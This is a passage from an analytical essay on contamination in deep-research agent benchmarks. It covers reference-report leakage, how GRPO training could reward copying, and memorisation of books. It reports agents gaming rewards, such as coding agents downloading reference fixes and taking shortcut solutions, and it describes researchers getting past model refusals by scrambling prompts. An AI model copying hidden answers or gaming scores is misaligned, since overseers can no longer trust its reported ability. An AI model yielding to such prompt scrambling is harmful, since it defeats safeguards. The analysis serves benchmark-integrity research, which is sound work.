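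The prompts also differed between agents. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, the three agents with the lowest recall, had a stricter prompt that allowed only papers with an arXiv entry. Zhang and colleagues note that the matches are concentrated in the weakest agents, but some of that weakness may come from the prompt. Because of a template error, Gemini's prompt described the field as "LLM alignment" whatever the survey was about.

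Zhang and colleagues dropped the survey titles from their later re-test because current agents can retrieve the source survey when they have its exact title. They also told the agents not to copy existing surveys.

### Seeing a title and reading a report

RubricAtlas comes closest to a direct measurement. Wang and colleagues, who are unconnected with Wiki Live Challenge, ran ten models with the same search tool and page reader. They based each task on a single broker report, turning its topic into a request that revealed none of the conclusions. After one failed run, they compared the agents on 98 tasks and searched each of the 980 trajectories for the title of the report behind its task.

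The reference report's title appeared in 53 trajectories (5.4%). Reports from these trajectories scored 0.7 points lower on a 100-point scale (95% interval −3.5 to 2.1). Wang and colleagues conclude that exposure was uncommon and had no detected benefit.

That is good enough for the RubricAtlas rankings. By the formula used for the short-answer tests, even a gain at the top of the interval would inflate an average score by only about 0.11 points (5.4% of 2.1), and the two leading agents were 2.0 points apart.

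The result says much less about what a reference report is worth to an agent that reads it. Most search results go unopened, and the count includes titles that appeared only in a list of results. Let *e* be the gain from reading the reference report, *r*<sub>1</sub> the share of runs counted as exposed in which the agent read it, and *r*<sub>0</sub> the share of the remaining runs in which the agent read it without the audit noticing. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference an auditor will observe is

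$$d = (r_1 - r_0)\,e$$

Suppose one in five of the exposed agents read the report, none of the others did, and reading it added ten points to a score. The observed difference would then average two points, which is inside the interval. The audit could easily have missed a ten-point gain, which is larger than the gap between any two agents on the main judge's scores except Claude, the leader, and MiniMax, which were 10.1 points apart.

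*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* found no reliable gain from suspicious web addresses. A report's title in a list of search results is more like those addresses than like the pages in that study that stated an answer.

The agents in RubricAtlas also had less to copy from than a person with a browser would. When an agent opened a page, it received only the parts that GPT-5 extracted as relevant to its goal. The prompt also prohibited using other institutions' research conclusions as evidence. Either feature could have reduced the gain, and Wang and colleagues say they did not isolate the effect of either. Despite the ban, 31% of the agents' reports contained brokers' material.

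The scoring may matter even more. A RubricAtlas rubric pools the analyses found in a median of 30 reports, and the report behind a task typically addresses only 57% of the rubric's questions, so an agent that reproduced it in full would leave more than two-fifths unanswered. As a rough comparison, the best agent's average completeness was 59.5 out of 100, though that is a different measure. When the team removed the source reports' support from the rubrics, only 14 of 912 questions dropped out, and no agent's score changed by more than 0.27 points. With a rubric like this, even agents that copied freely would probably show little or no gain. The result can't be assumed to hold for DeepResearch Bench II, where all 71 or so items for a task come from a single article.

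RubricAtlas could get a sharper answer from its existing data by comparing exposed and unexposed runs on only the questions that the source report addresses, where copying the report could produce a gain. The comparison would still count runs that saw only the report's title as exposed.

### What the audits leave mixed together

In all three audits, the runs that leaked differ from the others in ways that also affect the score, such as effort. In RubricAtlas, Claude made 53 searches and read 50 pages per report, while Gemini made 13 searches and read 5 pages. Within tasks, runs with more page reads tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.24 under one judge model and 0.16 under the other. An agent that opens more pages also has more chances to find the reference report, so a simple comparison of scores will attribute some of the benefit of extra effort to the leak.

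The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a weak agent may list whatever its search returns, including the survey it has been asked to reconstruct. In TaxoBench, the rank correlation between an agent's matches and its recall is about −0.4, compared with 0.64 between leakage and coverage in Wiki Live Challenge. The signs may differ only because of which agents happened to leak, so these correlations don't establish that leaks hurt in one test and help in the other.

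Topic popularity is a further complication. Across the 15 subject categories in Wiki Live Challenge, agents won more writing comparisons in categories where the Wikipedia articles had more page views (a correlation of 0.48). Wang and colleagues attribute this to information on popular subjects being easier to find. If so, the Wikipedia article is probably easier to find too. Leaks would then be more common on easy topics, where agents would have done well anyway. Comparing each agent only with itself would remove the effect of differences between agents, but not the effect of differences between topics.

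Each audit also defined exposure differently. Wiki Live Challenge counted citations of the target page, TaxoBench counted the survey's title in the agent's answer, and RubricAtlas counted the report's title in the search results or pages. The first two measures miss agents that read the reference report without mentioning it, and the last two can include agents that never opened it. Either error shrinks the observed difference between *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub>, so a null result from such an audit is weak evidence that the true effect is small.

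Citations are also a flawed measure, because the share of statements citing a Wikipedia page may reflect the page's layout as well as how much the agent took from it. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studies what determines which documents search agents credit. In one of its experiments, 113 documents appeared either as ordinary prose or as a list, with the same words in the same order. The change of layout alone had an estimated effect of 6.7 percentage points.

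The outcomes differ too. Wiki Live Challenge measured writing and fact coverage, TaxoBench measured the overlap between lists of papers, and RubricAtlas measured completeness against a pooled rubric. A leak could easily raise one of these scores without changing another, and the gap between the writing and coverage correlations may be a sign of this. So although all three results look reassuring, they can't be added up as if they measured the same thing.

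### The experiment that would settle it

The way around these problems is to let chance decide which runs get access to the reference report. An experimenter would take a set of tasks whose reference reports postdate the models' knowledge cutoffs, so that nothing the models remember muddies the comparison. The same agent would then attempt each task under three conditions, several times each, because search results vary from run to run. (OpenAI's o3 had a standard deviation of 3 points in recall over three runs of TaxoBench.)

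In the first condition, the search tool and the page reader withhold the reference report and every known copy. In the second, the reference report appears among the results of the agent's first search. In the third, a different expert report on the same question, of similar length and quality, appears in the same position.

The third condition is there because a reference report is also a good source. An agent that reads any expert's account of sinking deltas will probably write a better report on them, and nobody should call that improvement contamination. What makes a leak a leak is the extra credit for having read the one report that the score is based on. The experimenter can estimate that extra credit by grading every report twice, once on a rubric drawn from the reference report and once on a rubric drawn from another expert's report that no agent could reach. Writing *Y* for the average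 score, with "planted" for the second condition and "substitute" for the third, the quantity of interest is

$$D = \left(Y^{\text{ref}}_{\text{planted}} - Y^{\text{ref}}_{\text{substitute}}\right) - \left(Y^{\text{ind}}_{\text{planted}} - Y^{\text{ind}}_{\text{substitute}}\right)$$

where "ref" marks the rubric from the reference report and "ind" the independent one. If the reference report is simply the more informative of the two documents, both brackets rise and *D* stays near zero. If agents are taking the key's particular facts and emphases, only the first bracket rises.

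The logs should record separately whether the report appeared in the results, whether the agent opened it, how much text the agent received and how much of that text reappeared in the agent's report. The experiment can then separate two effects that the audits conflate. The difference in average reference-rubric score between all planted runs and all withheld runs is the effect of *access*. Dividing it by the share of planted runs in which the agent opened the report gives the effect of *reading* it, assuming that seeing only a title or search snippet has no effect. For example, if access raises the average score by 3 points and agents open the report in 30% of planted runs, reading it raises the score by about 10 points. A benchmark builder mainly needs the effect of access, but the effect of reading is needed to predict the score of an agent that opens the report more often.

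The experiment would not have to be enormous. The RubricAtlas interval of about ±2.8 points for 53 exposed runs implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. With 98 runs in each condition, comparing two conditions would give a margin of about 2.9 points, no better than the existing audit. With 980 runs in each, the total number in RubricAtlas, the margin would fall to about 0.9 points. These figures treat the runs as independent, and *D* would be somewhat noisier because it combines four averages.

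Money isn't much of an obstacle either. Running LangChain with GPT-5 on 100 articles cost the Wiki Live Challenge team $460.90, so one pass through all three conditions would cost about $1,400 before grading. LangChain is open source and relies on an outside search service, so an experimenter could edit the search results before they reached the agent. Outsiders can't do this with a closed product such as Perplexity's, and the three agents that leaked most in Wiki Live Challenge were all closed products. Outsiders can test those only in ways the companies allow, or with the companies' help.

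No published study appears to have run this experiment on report-writing agents. Han and colleagues did something similar with exams when they blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the same questions again. *CITECHOICE* has the right kind of control because it changes only one feature of a document between conditions, but it measures the credit the document receives rather than the quality of the agent's report. Even a well-run experiment would show only how agents behave today. An agent that ignores a survey it has found, as Qwen seems to have done, may have had no reason to use it, and training on a score relative to the reference report would give it one.

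## What a copied report earns, and what training does with the gain

The most an agent can gain by copying its reference report is the difference between what the copy would score and what the agent's own research would have scored:

$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{copy}} - S_{\text{own}}$$

Both terms depend on the scoring method. Under fact coverage, the leading agent in Wiki Live Challenge could have added about 69 points by copying, but in the side-by-side comparison, the leading agent would have lost about 8 points.

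A gain from copying also matters more in training than in testing, because in reinforcement learning it makes the model more likely to copy again. In a test, a copied report distorts one result but doesn't change the agent.

### Copying under the four scores

The table compares the best result from each benchmark's main experiment with the score of a faithful paraphrase of the reference report. DeepResearch Bench II measured the rubric score for a copy by grading each source article on its own rubric. The other three copy scores are calculated from the formulas.

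| Score | Best agent | Faithful copy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact coverage (Wiki Live Challenge) | 30.76% | close to 100% | about +69 |
| Rubric pass rate (DeepResearch Bench II) | 45.40% | about 90% or more | about +45 or more |
| Citation recall (TaxoBench) | 20.92% | 100% | about +79 |
| Criteria won side by side (Wiki Live Challenge) | 58.33% | about 50% | about −8 |

Under fact coverage, a full paraphrase loses points only where the software misreads it. An agent can also copy part of the report and gain in proportion. If its own research covers a share *C* of the facts, and it copies a share *u* of them without regard to which it already has, its coverage becomes

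$$C' = C + u\,(1 - C)$$

At 30% coverage, copying a tenth of the facts adds 7 percentage points and copying half adds 35. A small amount of copying could therefore change a ranking. Grok ranked ninth of eleven systems, with 20.73% coverage, and could have matched the leader by copying about one fact in eight.

The reference report also contains the facts that are hardest to find elsewhere. In a case study of the Wikipedia article on parasitic ants, Wang and colleagues found that every agent missed much of the specialist terminology and precise figures such as gene counts. An agent with the article open could copy a gene count as easily as a general definition.

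Rubric pass rates behave similarly. DeepResearch Bench II has about 71 items per task, so each item is worth about 1.4 points, and a copied paragraph that satisfies five items adds 7. Copying also helps with items that test the expert's analysis, which an agent would otherwise have to work out for itself, because a conclusion is no harder to paraphrase than a figure. The gain is much smaller if the rubric pools many reports, as in RubricAtlas, because a full copy of one report typically leaves much of the rubric unanswered.

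Citation recall is the easiest metric to inflate, because an agent can paste in a bibliography without reading any of the works. The gain depends on how many entries it copies. In ReportBench, OpenAI's agent cited so few works that copying the same number from the survey's bibliography would have raised its recall by only about three points, but its precision would have risen from 0.385 to 1. An auditor who checked only recall could easily miss this kind of copying.

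In a side-by-side comparison, a copy can at best tie. Wiki Live Challenge instructs its judge model to name a winner on every criterion, so when two articles are equally good, the judge has to choose based on something other than quality, such as their order. If the order is random, the copy wins about half the time. Copying would then raise Perplexity's win rate by about 23 points, from 27.38%, and that of Deep Researcher, the weakest system, by about 48 points, from 2.28%. LangChain with GPT-5, which won 53.62% of its comparisons, would lose almost 4 points.

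But the 50% limit applies only to a plain copy. An agent could start from the reference report and improve it by writing a clearer opening or adding a missing topic. The judge awards each criterion to one article, however narrow the margin, so slight improvements on all 39 criteria could in principle win all 39. Even Gemini-3-pro, the best writer, might benefit. It won 67.12% of comparisons on breadth but only 46.10% on neutrality, where Wikipedia's balanced wording could help it. The graded scores in DeepResearch Bench are less open to this strategy, because a slight improvement should lift the score only slightly above 0.5.

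### Why deleting citations to the reference isn't enough

Wiki Live Challenge's filter deletes statements that cite the original article, so it misses copied statements that don't cite it. Suppose a reference report contains 100 facts, and an agent finds 30 through its own research, then opens the report and copies 50 more.

If the agent cites the reference report for all 50 copied facts, the filter deletes them and coverage returns to 30%, as intended. If it instead cites the works in the reference report's footnotes, the filter leaves all 50 in place and coverage is 80%. If it cites the reference report for half of them and the footnoted works for the other half, coverage is 55%.

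The agent may cite the footnoted works without meaning to hide anything, because writers are supposed to cite original sources. When five copied facts share a paragraph with a single citation at the end, that citation determines whether all five are kept or removed.

The filter can also penalise an agent for disclosing that it used the reference report. Suppose the agent also found 10 of its own 30 facts in the reference report and cited it for those. The filter deletes them along with the 50, and coverage drops to 20%, lower than if the agent had never opened the reference report.

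A second check in Wiki Live Challenge is no better at detecting hidden copying. It measures the share of an agent's cited statements that the cited pages support, and the highest score was 67.60%. Wikipedia requires Good Articles to cite reliable sources for anything a reader might reasonably challenge, so an agent that copied both the facts and their footnotes would probably score well. The agent's trajectory would still show that it had opened the article, but neither check uses the trajectory.

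In a test, copying that the filter misses produces a wrong score. If a developer used filtered coverage as a training reward, the rollout that cited the reference report openly would receive 0.30 and the one that cited the report's footnotes would receive 0.80, so training would reinforce the kind of copying that the filter can't detect.

### How GRPO rewards the rollout that found the reference

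The published audits measured exposure rates in finished agents. Training can change these rates, and the effect depends on the algorithm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. In an older method called PPO, a second model estimates how much reward to expect, and training compares each result with that estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the second model and instead compares several attempts by the agent at the same prompt.

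Suppose the model makes *G* rollouts on a prompt and they receive rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>. The advantage of rollout *i* is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}_{\epsilon}(\rho_i)\,A_i\big) - \beta D\right]$$

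ρ<sub>i</sub> is the probability of rollout *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. *J* increases when rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely or those with a negative advantage become less likely. The clip function limits the size of each update. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed earlier version of itself, and β sets the penalty for that drift.

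Now take an invented example, in which a model makes eight rollouts on the question about sinking river deltas. Seven of them do the research and score 0.30. The eighth finds the hydrologists' review, paraphrases it and scores 0.90. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.1984, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{found}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.375}{0.1984} \approx +2.65 \qquad A_{\text{others}} = \frac{0.30 - 0.375}{0.1984} \approx -0.38$$

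(Software that divides by seven rather than eight when it computes the standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

The size of the gain makes no difference here. If the seven ordinary rollouts all score *a* and the eighth scores *a* + *g*, the mean is *a* + *g*/8. The eighth rollout is 7*g*/8 above the mean, and the standard deviation is √7 *g*/8. Therefore

$$A_{\text{found}} = \frac{7g/8}{\sqrt{7}\,g/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

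A leak worth 2 points gets the same advantage as one worth 60, provided the other seven rollouts are exactly equal. Real scores vary. If the seven ordinary scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the result becomes

$$A_{\text{found}} = \sqrt{7}\;\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2 + 8s^2}}$$

With *s* at 0.10, a 60-point gain still produces an advantage of 2.39, a 10-point gain produces 0.88, and a 2-point gain produces only 0.19. Training would therefore reward a copy strongly under fact coverage but weakly under a pooled rubric. For an agent that already wins 58% of side-by-side comparisons, *g* is negative, so training would discourage plain copying.

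The one successful copy also reduces what the model learns from the other seven rollouts. Suppose the best piece of real research scores 0.40, which is 0.10 above the average of the seven. Adding the copy to the group cuts that rollout's advantage from about 1 to 0.11, so training barely reinforces the better research.

GRPO also gives a single advantage to the whole rollout, so the search query that found the review, the decision to open it and the paraphrasing all become more likely. The model can carry these habits to other questions, including those in a test it has never seen.

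### How often a group contains a copy

If each rollout has a 5% chance of finding and using the reference report, the share of groups of eight with at least one such rollout is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

In a test, a 60-point gain on 5% of runs would raise the average score by 3 points. In training, the same 5% of runs would affect the updates from a third of the groups. This share is close to the exposure rate in RubricAtlas, though that rate also counts reports that agents never opened.

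The 34% assumes that finds are spread evenly, which is unlikely, because some reference reports are much easier to find than others. If a tenth of the prompts have a report that half of all rollouts find, and the rest have reports that nobody finds, the overall rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of groups contain a copy. Those groups would usually contain several. When *k* of the eight rollouts copy and the rest score equally, the advantages are

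$$A_{\text{found}} = \sqrt{\frac{8-k}{k}} \qquad A_{\text{others}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{8-k}}$$

When four of the eight rollouts in a group are copies, each copy has an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1. Copying could spread quickly once it began to raise rewards, since a rise in the copying rate from 5% to 10% would put at least one copy in 57% of groups. If all eight rollouts were equal copies, every advantage would be zero, so these comparisons would do nothing to reverse the copying.

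### Learning the reference through the reward

A model can also learn what a reference report contains without opening it. Suppose training repeats the same prompt many times, and the rubric requires the report to name a mismatch in the structure of jobs as the reason small cities lose workers. Some rollouts offer that explanation by chance and score slightly higher. After enough passes, the model gives the explanation every time, whether or not its research supports it. This is a form of recall leakage in which the model learns the content from its rewards rather than from the text. *Glasseek* has a similar category, "internal leakage", for benchmark-specific information that a model memorises during training, including the later stages.

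This route is slow because a reward can only strengthen what a rollout has already written. If a rollout has a 10% chance of giving the expert's explanation, 57% of groups of eight rollouts will contain it. If it has a 0.1% chance of guessing a gene count, ten passes through the prompt give 80 attempts and only about an 8% chance that at least one is right. The agent would probably learn the expert's main arguments and emphases from the reward long before it learned the figures, whereas retrieval gives it both at once.

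There is some indirect evidence that this could happen. *SAAS* (2026), a study of agents that search more than they need to, reports that the agents can answer more questions without searching as training proceeds. The models may be learning the answers, or getting better at using knowledge they already had.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for language models, guards against answering from memory by giving its search agent a positive reward only if it has made at least two successful tool calls. This stops an agent from skipping research altogether, but an agent could still make two searches and then write from memory. It could also use the two calls to find and open the reference report.

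### Shortcuts that search agents have learned

Search agents pick up unintended habits in training. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, trained a medical search agent with GRPO, mainly on the live web. They report that models tend to learn to force out an answer, even a wrong one, before running out of room, because a properly formatted answer earns some reward. They removed this incentive by giving 1.0 for a correct and well-formatted answer, 0.8 for a correct but badly formatted one, and nothing for a wrong one. The new reward does not depend on where the answer came from, so a correct, well-formatted answer copied from a leaked page would still earn 1.0.

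The same weakness is common. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, many methods for training agents to write search queries reward only the format and the accuracy of the final answer. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), agents trained with GRPO on outcomes alone made fewer and fewer tool calls, and came to rely on the last few clues in a question without checking the rest. With a modified version of GRPO that also gave credit for meeting rubric items with cited evidence, tool calls dipped at first and then kept rising.

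Training can reinforce a habit even when it lowers accuracy. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), training rewarded a searching agent for the final answer. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of runs with no recorded search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.0% to 21.8% over the same period, and to 19.2% by step 500. The agents kept writing reports and giving answers. *MultiAgent-OPD* does not establish which of its training choices caused the collapse.

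The shortcut most like copying a report comes from a simpler task. In *SAGE* (2025), a model was trained to rewrite search queries so that a search engine would return better results. The original queries already worked well, so repeating them unchanged earned a high reward, and the model quickly learned to do that. To prevent this, *SAGE* penalized any query identical to the input. A similar penalty for reports would catch word-for-word copying but not a paraphrase.

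None of these agents learned to look for the reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists copying paper abstracts as a risk in training research agents and recommends plagiarism detection, but it reports no case of such copying.

### Published fixes in the training of coding agents

The closest parallel is in coding, where a typical training task gives an agent a real software project with a known bug and rewards it if its repair passes a set of tests. The project's developers have usually fixed the bug already, and their fix is public. Like a reference report, the fix is an expert's answer that the agent could find instead of doing the work.

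Agents find reference fixes during training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents training with GRPO downloaded the original source code from GitHub. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), agents downloaded the reference fix in 1.9% of cases before the developers added defences, and read the project's history, where a fix may be recorded, in 4.6% to 20.5%. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents copying a working version of the missing code from another folder in the same project. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns that training can reinforce such behaviour and raise scores without improving ability.

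*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) measured how often an agent passed the tests when it had retrieved solution material. The training environment already hid later changes to each project and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it, but the agent still retrieved such material in 4.32% of rollouts. Those rollouts passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. The comparison is between different rollouts, so some of the gap could arise because fixes are easier to find for easier tasks.

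If finding the solution caused the whole gap, it would raise the average pass rate by only about half a percentage point. But if 4.32% of rollouts found the solution, about 30% of groups of eight would contain at least one that did. The reward for copying would be weaker than in the sinking-deltas example. If every task had a 60% pass rate, rollouts that retrieved a solution would have an average advantage of about 0.25, because many would have passed anyway and some fail even with the solution. A reference report could provide a much larger advantage if few honest rollouts score near the top.

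The Qwen Team also report results from three versions of a standard coding test, after filtering out poor training tasks and adding a monitor of the agent's behaviour. The rate of problems solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of the same set of problems, the total fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who saw only the total would have thought these changes had made the agent worse.

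The 4.32% and 28.57% figures come from different tasks and count different behaviours, so they don't show that shortcuts grew during training. Copying is also easier to learn in coding than in report writing. A published fix passes the tests by design, and an agent can apply it in a few steps. A reference report takes longer to use, and a partial copy earns partial credit.

### A prediction that nobody has tested

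No published experiment appears to have measured whether report-writing agents find or use their reference reports more often as training proceeds. The claim that training will increase reference leakage is therefore a prediction. It follows from how GRPO works and has some support from evidence on coding agents, but it could be wrong.

Exposure rates differ widely among finished agents. *Glasseek* tested several open models on short-answer search questions and counted the runs in which they tried to reach leaked material. The rate was 2.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 11.2% for Agents-A1. On the runs where it had leaked, Agents-A1 was right 91.6% of the time. Blocking the leaks lowered that figure to 46.5% and took 5.1 points off its overall score. A leakage rate measured for one agent on one test therefore can't be assumed to hold for another agent or test. Differences in training may explain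 the spread, but *Glasseek* does not follow any of the models through training.

The strongest reason to doubt the prediction is that training may reduce searching. An agent that makes fewer tool calls has fewer chances to find its reference report. The evidence conflicts. Tool calls fell in *Chaining the Evidence* when only the final answer was rewarded, but *SAAS* reports that such rewards can make agents search far too much. Training on reports may instead increase searching, as happened with the rubric-based version in *Chaining the Evidence*, because an agent has to gather a lot of material to satisfy dozens of rubric items. If so, the rewards that developers favour for long reports would also give agents more chances to find the reference.

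The agent might also not learn to copy if copying is rare during training. If only one rollout in a thousand used the reference report, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain a copy, and ordinary variation in scores might outweigh its effect. Training on a frozen corpus that leaves out the reference reports would remove the opportunity to copy.

A developer could test the prediction by training the same model twice on the same prompts, once with the reference reports available to the search tool and once without. At regular intervals, both versions would attempt fresh questions with findable reference reports, and the developer would record how often and how early each version opened those reports. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), which builds training questions that resist shortcuts, tracks a similar measure, how late in a trajectory the answer first appears. If the version trained with access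 opened more reference reports on the fresh questions, and opened them sooner, it would have learned a general habit of looking for the source behind a question. If the difference appeared only on the questions it had trained on, it would more likely have learned where those particular reports were.

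## Recalling the reference report from pretraining

The risk of recall leakage depends on how much of a document a model retains from training, and the best measurements of that come from studies of books.

### How a model comes to reproduce a document

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. The model keeps only general patterns of language and fact from most documents, but it keeps the exact wording of some, which researchers call memorisation.

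The probability that a model continues a passage word for word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \Pr(\text{token } t \mid \text{all the text before it})$$

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it reproduces a 50-token passage verbatim about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 61% of the time. Long verbatim recall therefore requires near certainty about every token, which a model almost never has for text it hasn't memorised.

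In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this calculation to test 14 open models on 200 books. Starting about every ten characters in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over random passages, and averages hide the extremes. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection the books came from, but effectively all of *1984*.

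The table shows how much of two novels each model would reproduce verbatim at least 1% of the time. All three models had both novels in their training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the novels, since the web is full of quotations from famous books. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote. Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a Bible passage and part of a Barack Obama speech that another book quotes.

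Larger models generally memorise more, but models of similar size also differ. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while comparable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%.

Prompt length matters too, because a model may retain a passage that a short prompt doesn't bring out. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens of the book, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800.

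### Whole books, and what they imply for reports

Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book from just the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D". The only other text Cooper and colleagues supplied was the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried something similar on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, told it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They measured how much of the book the output reproduced in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For *Harry Potter*, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0%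 from GPT-4.1.

These figures don't rank the models by how much they remember. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain instruction, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the team had scrambled the instruction's spelling and word order, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect refusal more than memory. *Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. The team tried eleven in-copyright books, mostly ones Llama was known to have memorised, and most runs recovered 10% or less.

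Neither study tested surveys or institutional reports, but the results suggest that a model will rarely recite one at length. A review of sinking deltas might appear on a journal's site and in a few repositories, far fewer places than a famous novel. A research task also prompts the model with a question rather than the review's opening page. Wikipedia articles are more likely to be recited because many other sites copy them.

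A model could still remember parts of a report that it can't recite in full, because abstracts, press releases and later papers repeat the report's main findings. A rubric drawn from the report is likely to include those findings.

### Reciting, paraphrasing and knowing

Suppose an agent's report on sinking deltas matches the hydrologists' review in three places. The report repeats a 60-word passage verbatim, paraphrases the review's estimate of how fast one city is sinking, and states that pumping groundwater makes land subside. If the agent opened no page containing any of this, all three matches came from the model's training, but they are different kinds of evidence.

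The identical passage is verbatim recall, and a program can find it by comparing the two texts. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the match. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on a novel published after the models were trained. Outside the copyright notice and popular quotations, they found no passage that the models had even a 10<sup>−13</sup> percent chance of continuing exactly. The model may still have learned the words from another document that quoted them, as with Phi 4 and the Bible passage, rather than from the review itself.

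The model may have paraphrased the city's sinking rate from its memory of the review, but it might also have learned the figure from the satellite study that the review cites. The statement about groundwater is almost certainly general knowledge found in thousands of documents. In principle, the difference is whether the model would still have known the fact if the review had been missing from its training data. Testing this would require retraining the model without the review, and the answer might still differ from fact to fact.

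Fact coverage gives equal credit for all three. Only the first two are recall leakage, and only the first can be detected from the wording. A check for copied text would therefore miss a model that had learned the review's contents thoroughly and restated them in different words.

### Answering search questions without searching

The most direct test for remembered answers is to remove the search tool. *Glasseek* did this with BrowseComp, whose short answers are supposed to require extensive browsing. With no access to the web or local files, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions. A group of open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, averaged 1.5%.

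*Glasseek* attributes the 28% to the growing breadth of the model's knowledge. This is plausible, because a model that knows a lot about obscure films and minor universities can sometimes guess which one fits a list of clues. But the test rules out only retrieval, and a model that had memorised the answers could also give them without searching. Agents have found BrowseComp answers on the web, so training data may have included them too. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the smaller models doesn't show which explanation is right, because larger models tend both to know more and to memorise more.

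Broad knowledge alone doesn't easily explain one result in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026). In its closed-book tests, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts, the highest figure among the models tested. Yet MiniMax, with 230 billion parameters, is the smallest of the seven open models in the study, and it scored lowest of all eleven models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of broad expert knowledge. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the closed-book settings differed between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had to answer with its reasoning mode switched off.

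A better test would use new, unpublished questions about facts as old and obscure as those in BrowseComp. If GPT-5.5 still answered about 28% correctly, broad knowledge would probably explain its BrowseComp score. A much lower score would suggest that it had memorised BrowseComp answers.

### Searching, or checking a guess

A model that remembers an answer may still search, but only for a page that confirms it. To test for this, *LiveBrowseComp* used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents and deleted every document that supported the correct answer. The agents could search normally but could find only irrelevant or misleading material.

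The first two columns of scores below give the percentage of questions a model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts, without tools in the first column and with the supporting documents removed in the second. The last two give average accuracy with ordinary web search on BrowseComp and on a new set of recent questions, respectively.

| Model | No tools | Evidence removed | BrowseComp, web search | Recent questions, web search |
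|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses, and perform worse when they can't. The instructions may account for some of the drop. The closed-book instructions told models to make their best guess when unsure. The default search instructions instead told them to cross-check credible sources, so an agent that abandons an unsupported guess is following its instructions.

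The search records are more direct evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries relied on information from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved page, and the share rose above 60% late in a search. When a search returned supporting evidence, agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Queries that begin with a hunch don't prove memorisation, since human researchers follow hunches too, but they show how an agent could remember a figure and then find a proper citation for it.

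The recent questions were meant to remove the advantage of memory. Each of the 335 depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the test was built, and the builders excluded widely reported events. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drops from BrowseComp ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, a lower range than the "25–40 points" in the paper's abstract.

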